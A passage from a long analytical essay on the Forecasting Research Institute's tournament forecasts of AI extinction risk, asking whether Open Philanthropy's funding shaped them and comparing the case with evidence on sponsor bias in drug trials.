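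The interviews also shifted the topics toward AI risk. Harm from AI made up 20% of the topics raised by the new questions, against 7% on the forecasting sites, and the alignment of AI with human goals made up 20% against 12%. Critics of Open Philanthropy worry about this sort of shift in attention. It reflects the views of the experts interviewed, who were highly concerned and whose average forecast for AI extinction was 17%. (The tournament's AI experts had a median of 3%, though a few very high forecasts can pull an average well above the median.) But the people who judged the questions were skeptics, and they valued questions about concrete harm more than the usual ones. Worried experts may therefore know which warning signs to look for even if they are poor judges of how likely a disaster is.

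The factor of nine is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight raters making quick guesses about tiny probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues also admit that all their experts were worried and all their superforecasters were skeptical, so they can't tell whether expertise or opinion led the groups to prefer different questions.

### What the renewals were paying for

Defenders of Open Philanthropy treat the later grants as proof that it tolerates unwelcome findings. A less flattering interpretation is that it was paying for forecasting methods, which it had valued since 2016, or for someone to explain away the low AI extinction forecasts.

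The grants' stated purposes emphasise forecasting methods. A funder that wants better ways to forecast rare events has a reason to renew FRI's grant whether the tournament's AI extinction forecast is 0.38% or 38%, so the renewal is weaker evidence that the funder tolerates inconvenient results than it would be if FRI had only the low forecast to offer. It is still some evidence, because a foundation that punished grantees for such results would have been unlikely to increase FRI's funding by 60%.

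The idea that Open Philanthropy was paying to have the low forecasts explained away has less support. The conditional trees study started in May 2022, before the tournament had produced any forecasts, so it could not have been a response to them. The adversarial collaboration does fit the idea, since it was meant to find out why the groups disagreed. The most convenient answer for a funder worried about AI risk would have been that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, but Rosenberg and colleagues report "moderate evidence against" this. This finding was the second unwelcome result Open Philanthropy had funded, and 11 months after FRI published it, the foundation made its largest grant to the institute.

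The renewals can't rule out subtler pressure through the selection of proposals. FRI's smaller AI grants funded work on red lines and tripwires, and a researcher who knows which kinds of proposals get funded will write more of them.

### Whether Open Philanthropy changed its mind

Schukraft did not say that the tournament had changed anyone's estimate of the risk, and neither his announcement nor the later grant descriptions mention a change in the AI budget. The foundation continued to fund AI safety. Longterm Wiki (2026) records a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, in September 2025, nearly three times the general support FRI received earlier that year. One large grant is not enough to infer what the foundation would have spent if the superforecasters had agreed with it.

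A foundation that fully accepted the 0.38% extinction forecast could still think AI safety a good use of money, since at today's population that means about 30 million expected deaths. Continued spending therefore doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy had a closed mind. But a funder gives up little by praising a challenge if it then carries on as before. Although the prize and the renewals are good evidence that Open Philanthropy let people disagree with it, they do little to show that the disagreement affected where its money went.

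Coefficient Giving, as the foundation is now called, closed its Forecasting Fund, which had supported FRI, on 30 March 2026. It still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI. FRI's general support should last until about early 2028. If FRI then has to apply to the AI fund, the people judging its proposals will be running a programme that a low forecast calls into question. They will also know the subject better and may ask FRI more useful questions.

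Nuño Sempere, who writes a forecasting newsletter, lost some of his own support at about the same time. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026), he told readers that he felt "a bit more free to speak now" about the foundation's forecasting grants because a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed. He is only one grantee, and he was discussing grantmaking rather than AI risk, but he was admitting to self-censorship that grant records can't show.

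## How critics, skeptics and defenders cited the results

Most people who cited the tournament were arguing about whether AI is dangerous and took little interest in who had paid for the forecasts. Risk skeptics used the 0.38% forecast as a reason to worry less, while people worried about AI looked for reasons to discount it. Others thought the gap between the 0.38% and 3% forecasts showed that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers.

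### The first reports

The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (2023) appeared on 10 July, the day FRI released its working paper. Its subheading emphasised that superforecasters were more optimistic than AI experts. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the article also gave both groups' medians for extinction and catastrophe, so readers could see that 0.38% was only one of four figures. That May, the Center for AI Safety had published a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The center links to the article on its website, which a group trying to bury the low forecast would be unlikely to do.

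In *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blogger trusted the superforecasters more than the experts because the superforecasters had a better track record. The blogger still concluded that AI was "a genuine concern", noting that both groups ranked it high on the list of threats.

### TeddyW's post and the replies

TeddyW (2023), a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, drew the opposite conclusion that same month in the three-sentence *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*. TeddyW argued that "We should all revise our views on AI xrisk" because superforecasters put AI extinction risk at 0.38%, compared with the experts' 3.9%, and Tetlock's earlier research had found superforecasters significantly better at prediction.

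The experts' figure should have been 3%. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference page, has the same mistake and also gives the superforecasters' catastrophe forecast as 2.31% instead of 2.13%. TeddyW's omission of the catastrophe forecasts matters more than either error, because a chance of about one in 50 that AI kills over a tenth of humanity is still a serious danger.

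One commenter questioned whether these superforecasters were representative of good forecasters in general. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, had estimated in September 2022 that misaligned AI had a 25% chance of taking over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came first. That is about 66 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, though part of the difference arises because an AI could take over without killing everyone. Another commenter suggested, somewhat sarcastically, that Tetlock's way of sampling forecasters might be better than picking forecasters you happen to know. The answer was that Samotsvety's record looked better than the median superforecaster's, especially on AI.

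A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that three of the strongest performers in recent public forecasting contests (Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford) all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that social ties could have influenced both which forecasters got noticed and what they believed. Picking out good forecasters when their views on AI are already known can also introduce the same kind of selection bias that critics see in the expert group.

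The most damaging reply to TeddyW disputed the evidence from Tetlock's earlier research that superforecasters beat experts. In the main study cited for that claim, the organisers used a sophisticated algorithm to combine the amateurs' forecasts, but took the experts' forecasts from a prediction market with little trading. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. If that is right, some of the superforecasters' advantage came from the algorithm, and their record is a weaker reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%.

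One commenter thought the experts' median was probably too high as well, because people already worried about AI were more likely to volunteer. The commenter mistook the effective altruism meetups that many experts had attended for AI meetups. Correcting this strengthens the argument, since it would be normal for an AI expert to attend an AI meetup.

Another participant in the thread was baffled by how low the superforecasters' estimate was and saw no strong reason to change position until someone could explain the gap. But disagreement with capable people is a reason to be less confident and to recheck one's reasoning, even when the disagreement is unexplained.

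### Alexander's essay

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found the result more troubling. He had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%. In his July 2023 essay on the tournament, he asked whether he had to change his mind and looked for flaws that would justify keeping his estimate.

Alexander first checked the forecasts on questions with plenty of historical precedent. From past plagues, he estimated about a 20% chance of a major natural pandemic by 2100, before allowing for better medicine. The experts forecast 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he thought both reasonable. The groups also broadly agreed about how much the planet would warm. They disagreed about events without a precedent, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. Alexander concluded that the forecasters weren't stupid, but because the groups diverged where there was no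 precedent, their good answers on other questions are little evidence of which group was right about AI.

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, so its forecasts may have been out of date. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% in a year. The same proportional increase would have raised the superforecasters' estimate from 2.13% to about 5%. Alexander doubted that they would have moved that far. Most of them already expected advanced AI by 2100, so news that it might come sooner did not affect their main reason for optimism. When FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, they mostly stuck to their answers.

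He then tried to work out where he and the superforecasters disagreed. Based partly on Metaculus, he guessed that they gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) about a 50% chance of following it. Those estimates could explain their lower catastrophe forecast without any special optimism about making AI safe. But they put the chance of extinction so far below that of catastrophe that they must also have thought AI was much more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone.

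The first half of this guess looks doubtful, because the skeptics in FRI's later study expected AI to become very capable but still thought it unlikely to destroy humanity this century. The second half fits the teams' remarks about remote tribes.

McCluskey's account of the debates, more than anything else, tempted Alexander to discount the forecasts. He found it easy to defer to experts in the abstract, but much harder once he heard that they had used arguments he had already rejected. He thought that many participants had never properly encountered the case that AI could cause extinction, and that a couple of months spent on dozens of questions wasn't enough time to absorb it.

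Some of McCluskey's readers disagreed. One said that AI extinction arguments "aren't quantum physics" and that a ten-year-old could understand the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. On this view, the superforecasters understood the idea and found it implausible. Another reader asked how an AI that wanted everyone dead would manage to kill them all, given that supply chains are easy to sabotage and that even determined genocides have left survivors. A tournament participant made the opposite complaint to McCluskey's, saying that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with critics such as Quintin Pope. McCluskey and this participant may well both have been right about the people they met.

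Alexander lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He would have reached that range by averaging his own number with the superforecasters' 0.38% and giving theirs between a quarter and two-fifths of the weight. This was a substantial concession, but his estimate was still far above those of both groups. He joked that all the best forecasters endorsed refusing to budge, since neither group had budged when faced with the other.

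He declined to change his view again after FRI published its eight-week study, saying he had already updated on this result once. Some of the same skeptics took part in both exercises, so he was right not to treat the second as wholly new opinion. But the skeptics in the second had examined the subject at length, which greatly weakened his best excuse for discounting the first exercise.

### Other reasons for setting the number aside

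In a later forum debate, someone who follows AI closely argued that the superforecasters' opinions should change nobody's mind. This writer said we should defer to people who have a good record on the exact subject, whose profession strongly selects for being right about it, whose arguments hold up, or who are honest and much cleverer than we are. In the writer's view, superforecasters met none of these conditions. For example, they reasoned that new technologies rarely cause extinctions, but the writer thought a superintelligent machine would be more like a new species than a new technology.

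An opponent called this partly circular, because the writer was using a personal view of AI to judge the arguments of people who rejected that view. The writer agreed that it was partly circular but didn't consider this a flaw, since whether someone's arguments seem correct is one of the few tests an outsider can apply. This test is fair, but it nearly always favours people who already agree with you, so it can do little to correct a mistake you share with them.

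A former Metaculus employee said that the professional forecasters they had talked to often knew almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and, more bafflingly, didn't want to know. That supports McCluskey's account of 2022, but it can't explain the low forecasts of the skeptics in FRI's second study, who had read about the arguments.

Another forum writer normally deferred to Metaculus on most questions about the future, but gave AI a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and noticed that the tournament hadn't changed that estimate. The writer had some grounds for the exception, since researchers have little data on long-range forecasting and Metaculus's own forecasts implied very different chances of disaster. Still, people who defer to forecasters except when they disagree about AI get little check on their own views about AI.

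People on the other side misused FRI's work too. One forum writer cited the second study as evidence that nearly all superforecasters were AI skeptics, with an average "P(doom)" of 0.12% even after months of discussion. But FRI had chosen those skeptics because they already put the risk below 1%, so the study could not show what superforecasters in general believe. "P(doom)" also suggests something broader than the near-total collapse the question described. A member of the skeptical group protested elsewhere that its members had broadly agreed AI risk was "a serious, neglected problem".

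### Too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, refused to trust either group. They called the tournament the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, and treated its results as proof that even the best such exercise doesn't produce numbers a government can use. They drew attention to how widely the forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 were spread within each group:

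| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

They pointed out that the top right figure is at least 100 times the bottom left one. That comparison is between a worried expert and an unworried superforecaster, so a large gap is expected. The spread in the experts' own row is more troubling, because a quarter of the specialists gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Those two cutoffs differ by a factor of 48, among people whom a policymaker might expect to agree.

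Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but there's no such theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations, they found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

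Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions, the usual reason to trust their personal judgement, can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their forecasts would differ on only one question in 100, and then only slightly.

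If the lowest allowed forecast is ε, the number of questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic scoring rule and as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule, another common scoring rule. With ε at 1%, that means about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule. The totals are this large partly because the example gives the forecasters different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If both answered the same questions, as people did in the tournament, roughly 100,000 would be enough. The tournament had only 59, so the conclusion still holds.

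Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the tournament's results will influence later tournaments. Forecasters paid through reciprocal scoring can now look up the last group's forecasts. They could start from the published medians of 0.38% and 3%, adjust a little, and reach an agreement that reflects those medians more than any new evidence.

Parts of their argument are weaker. They say that everyone in the tournament had deep expertise on the topic, but most of the superforecasters didn't. This matters because disagreement among experts suggests that the question has no good answer, while disagreement between experts and non-experts may only mean that some of them need to learn more about the subject. They also suspect that forecasters lean towards high estimates because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. That may apply to other forecasting groups, but few of the tournament's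 superforecasters had ties to the movement.

If forced to choose between the two medians, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters' figure, and they think even that figure, 0.38%, could be a vast overestimate. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI should carry the burden of proof. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. A Metaculus employee published a longer rebuttal, arguing that probabilities for unique events can be useful in policy.

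Another reader objected to quoting 0.38% as a reason to do nothing. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expects engineers to deflect it. The chance of an impact is low only because of the planned deflection, and cancelling the mission would raise it. The superforecasters may likewise have assumed that companies and governments would work on AI safety. Their forecast isn't an estimate of the risk if nobody did.

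### The numbers in an economic model

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) used the tournament's pathogen forecasts to examine whether faster science is worth having if it also helps terrorists engineer viruses. Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, treated these forecasts as the "gold standard" and thought anyone who preferred other numbers should have to explain why. He left AI out of the analysis, partly because companies are driving its progress outside the academic system that science funders can influence.

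The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the experts gave about 10%. When Clancy converted the answers into yearly risks, the experts' figure was 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times for extinction. When he counted only deaths, the benefits of science far outweighed the danger. Once he included extinction, the result depended on whose forecasts he used. In one version of the model, the experts' forecasts implied that speeding up science would do more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the danger to outweigh the benefits.

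Clancy's preference for the superforecasters, the less alarming group, is notable because he was on Open Philanthropy's staff, although he published under a disclaimer that his views weren't necessarily the foundation's. But the choice favoured funding more science and didn't threaten the foundation's AI programme. His results support Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint better than anything in their own essay, because the model's recommendation can reverse when the user switches from one group of forecasters to the other.

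### Accusations about money

The comment that came closest to alleging funder bias in these debates was under TeddyW's post, where a member called John wrote that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate the dangers, and that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to enter the field. A reader of Alexander's essay similarly professed to be "shocked, shocked" that people with careers in existential risk expected more catastrophes. The reader suggested that they had either joined the field because they were worried or needed the income, but admitted to not being quite that cynical.

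Several people answered John. One said that the tournament had recruited AI specialists rather than AI safety workers, but later became less sure how much the two groups differed. Another said that anyone who wanted to get rich could find many better careers. John replied that safety workers' jobs and standing still depend entirely on the risk being high. A third pointed out that AI developers have just as much reason to downplay the danger, so incentives can explain any forecast equally well. Selection could also have affected the superforecasters, since a good forecaster who became worried about AI might have left forecasting to work on safety.

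Alexander's reader and John both accused the tournament's experts of having a personal stake, but neither mentioned a foundation. John took the experts' higher forecast as a sign that careers distort judgement, while Open Philanthropy's defenders take the publication of the lower forecast as a sign that funders don't distort it. Both could be right, because a funder can allow an unwelcome forecast to be published and still support a field in which people worried about AI have better careers.

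Neither Alexander nor TeddyW discussed who had paid for the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't either, though part of their essay covered reasons why risk estimates might be too high. They blamed self-selection and an "echo chamber" in the AI safety community, an explanation that is close to the selection claim but doesn't depend on a donor directing the selection.

It is unclear whether Sacks, Weiss-Blatt or the other critics of "doom funding" have ever mentioned the result, or whether anyone has cited it in testimony to legislators. The critics could have cited the 0.38% forecast because it supports their view that the alarm is exaggerated, but they would have had to explain why an institute that depended so heavily on Open Philanthropy published it.

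People who believe Open Philanthropy paid for the tournament may be confusing it with the second study. The executive summary of FRI's report on that study names the foundation as the study's funder, a few lines after describing the project as a follow-up to the tournament.

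## How the forecasts have fared since 2022

The accuracy of the 0.38% forecast is a separate question from who paid for it. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but FRI has started scoring the tournament's forecasts about the near future. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

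### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its accuracy report on 2 September 2025. By the middle of that year, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The tournament had 59 numbered questions, but many asked about several dates or quantities, which presumably explains the higher count.) The 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI compared participants' accuracy with that of a sample of educated members of the public and two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend.

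The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. The public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

Beating the public was a modest achievement, since individual forecasters failed to beat either of two algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the past trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so predicting no change worked well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. The 0.38% forecast for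 AI extinction is also a median, so it should benefit in the same way, but a median only cancels errors that point in different directions.

Most of the errors on AI were in the same direction. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
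| MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid improvement in language models drove all four of these results, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the experts would have assigned the actual outcomes about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results count as a single surprise, the experts' advantage is closer to the ratio of the averages, about 2.5. The experts deserve more credit on AI capabilities, but we can't tell how much more from four related tests.

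In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters seem to expect less technological change than specialists do, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. This general tendency is a more natural explanation for their low AI extinction forecasts than any funder's opinion.

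Forecasters had made similar mistakes about AI before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's 2021–2023 experiment, in which AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. In one example from *AI forecasting two years in*, users of the forecasting site Hypermind gave a median forecast of 72.5% for MMLU, when two existing systems combined would already have scored 74.2%.

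### From test scores to extinction

A forecaster might think extinction is unlikely because they believe AI won't become powerful enough to kill everyone, or because they believe it won't do so even if it could. The benchmark results are evidence against only the first belief.

The survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much that belief mattered. When superforecasters were told to assume AGI by 2070, their median forecast for AI extinction rose to about 4.4 times its previous level. The same increase would take the tournament's 0.38% to about 1.7%, still below the experts' 3%. The experts had underestimated AI too, so their forecast would presumably also rise.

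In FRI's eight-week study, the two sides broadly agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100 but still ended far apart on the risk. This is stronger evidence that they mainly disagree about what happens next, such as how quickly AI gains power, whether anyone stops it and how hard it is to kill everyone.

FRI also checked whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried. It divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

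The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers had given lower forecasts of AI extinction, which looked like a reason to trust low numbers. The participants who were best at predicting events showed no such tendency, which removes some of the support for the 0.38% forecast. But with only 38 questions, few of them about AI, FRI could easily have missed a weak relationship in either direction.

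Three months before the tournament, Karger and colleagues warned that existential risk offers only "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Extending forecasters' track records to distant questions is still an open problem, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they judged the latest estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

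The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have made another large mistake about capabilities, but that wouldn't show whether AGI is likely to kill everyone.

### Expectations catch up

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with a sample of the public for comparison. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 survey. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters expect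 it by 2047 and the experts by 2050.

AGI here means a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. These dates are hard to compare with the superforecasters' earlier answers, which depended heavily on the definition of AGI.

A question that FRI asked twice is a better guide to whether people have changed their minds. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the superforecasters' average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which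 closed more than half of the gap between the two groups.

On some measures, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. One measure is how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for an AI system to complete it 80% of the time. The median superforecaster expected this to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

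In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, scored 18 months of forecasts. He concluded in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts' forecasts were better but still too slow. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. The result suits Todd's own position, although he marked several of his own forecasts as also too slow. He noted that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

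Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favorable assessment of forecasters. In the survey it reviewed, the median forecast was about right on two of five benchmarks, fairly close on two others and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some respondents had apparently not extrapolated the existing trend, a simple method that beat individual forecasters in the tournament.

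### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

No one appears to have published a new superforecaster median for AI extinction since the tournament and its follow-up survey. The 0.38% forecast predates ChatGPT, so it may not reflect what superforecasters think now.

LEAP asked the closest recent question, about catastrophe as the tournament defined it, in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts if AI progress is slow, with AI as a capable assistant, and if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' median forecasts without either assumption, along with forecasts by AI models.

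| Forecasts made in 2026 of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave, even though AI had advanced faster than the tournament's experts expected. The most likely explanation is that FRI asked different people. LEAP includes economists and industry leaders, while many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism. The lower figure gives some support to critics who thought the choice of experts had raised the 2022 forecasts, but it isn't conclusive, because specialists may also have become less worried for other reasons.

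The forecasts by AI models come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that FRI launched in September 2026. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. One reason FRI gives for consulting them is that a model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark that July. But their record, like the human one, includes no scored forecasts about 2050. The models may also have learned the tournament's published medians from their training text, in which case their forecasts are partly derived from the tournament's.

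Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in the dashboard's questions about smaller losses of life or money, because people can observe those losses and perhaps learn something about larger risks. On a similar question in LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts here, so a low extinction forecast evidently doesn't come from thinking AI is harmless.

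Forecasts can vary greatly with the threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition included a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so the result doesn't contradict LEAP's 0.3%. IDM cites the tournament alongside the study but quotes only the 3% forecast for extinction and doesn't mention the superforecasters.

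### Independence, accuracy and drift

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are not evidence that anyone influenced them, because people can be wrong without any pressure from a funder. People close to a funder can also make accurate forecasts. The tournament's experts had more ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts on the AI benchmarks were still closer to the actual results.

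Defenders of Open Philanthropy can cite the 0.38% forecast as evidence that the funder tolerates unwelcome findings, even if the forecast was much too low, because FRI still published it. Critics who say that funded research is more alarming than the evidence warrants need a baseline for what the evidence does warrant. The 0.38% is a weak baseline because the same forecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to AI winning an olympiad gold by a certain deadline, and it did so.

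A critic could also cite the accuracy report as a sign that FRI was drifting towards its funder's view. By September 2025, Open Philanthropy was by far FRI's largest known funder and had made its biggest grant to the institute seven months earlier. FRI then published the report, whose results weakened the forecast most awkward for the foundation.

The project's history makes ordinary scoring a better explanation than a wish to please the funder. The organisers had planned from the start to check short-run accuracy. They wrote the questions in 2022, and FRI had no control over how well AI systems then performed. An institute that wanted to please a worried funder would also have had little reason to emphasise that the two groups were equally accurate overall, or that worried people were no better at forecasting.

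FRI's later work doesn't lean consistently towards alarm either. It published the experts' lower forecast for catastrophe in 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) stress that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan, who considers extinction probabilities misleading, advises the panel and thinks it is extremely valuable.

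The case for drift is stronger when it concerns emphasis. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that FRI's summary of a LEAP survey made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has its own reason to object. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI also revised its first LEAP report after readers found a mistake in how it had framed a question. Overstating AI progress attracts readers whoever the funder is, so both episodes are weak evidence about Open Philanthropy's influence.

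A more relevant omission is that FRI's 2026 summary of catastrophic risks gives the experts' medians for AI catastrophe but not the superforecasters'. FRI had shown the two groups side by side in 2023. Publishing both again, and asking the superforecasters about extinction again, would show whether they still believe their 0.38% forecast.

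## How much one case can show about funder bias

The tournament is a single study, and nobody can know what the same researchers would have published with different funding. Medicine has faced this problem for over a century. In 1917 the pharmacologist Torald Sollmann complained that researchers who worked with drug makers were helping to establish "the commercial value of the article" more than its scientific value. According to the James Lind Library, nobody investigated such bias empirically for another six decades. In 1980 Elina Hemminki examined 566 reports of psychiatric drug trials that companies had submitted in licensing applications. Since then researchers have mostly argued about sponsors' influence by tallying results across many studies, because a single trial's result can nearly always be explained by something other than its funding.

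### What the counting found

The best-known estimate comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. Studies funded by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

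A ratio of 1.27 is a serious bias, but it leaves many exceptions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would, and the other 36 would disappoint the company that paid for them. A defender of the drug industry could truthfully cite one of those 36 as a case where a company funded a study, disliked the result and let it be published, even though the industry's research as a whole was biased in its favour.

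Good methods don't rule out funder bias. Cochrane found that company-sponsored drug studies were about as sound as the others on the standard checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Cochrane reviewer Lisa Bero said in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) that the field had no standard tool that counted industry sponsorship as a source of bias. So it is only mildly reassuring that The Unjournal's evaluators traced none of the tournament paper's flaws to a funder. Checking whether a study's conclusions match its results is more useful, since they matched less often in the company-sponsored studies.

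Even a count of many studies can mislead, because companies may pay to test the drugs that work best. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same pair of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs in the study, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker funded the trial.

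Oostrom found little difference in how the sponsors had designed their trials, which were similar in dosage, length and mix of patients. Most of the gap came from unpublished trials, and it shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. A reader who saw only one of Wyeth's two disappointing trials would have learned almost nothing about the other 12, or about any that went unpublished.

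### Foundations and drug companies

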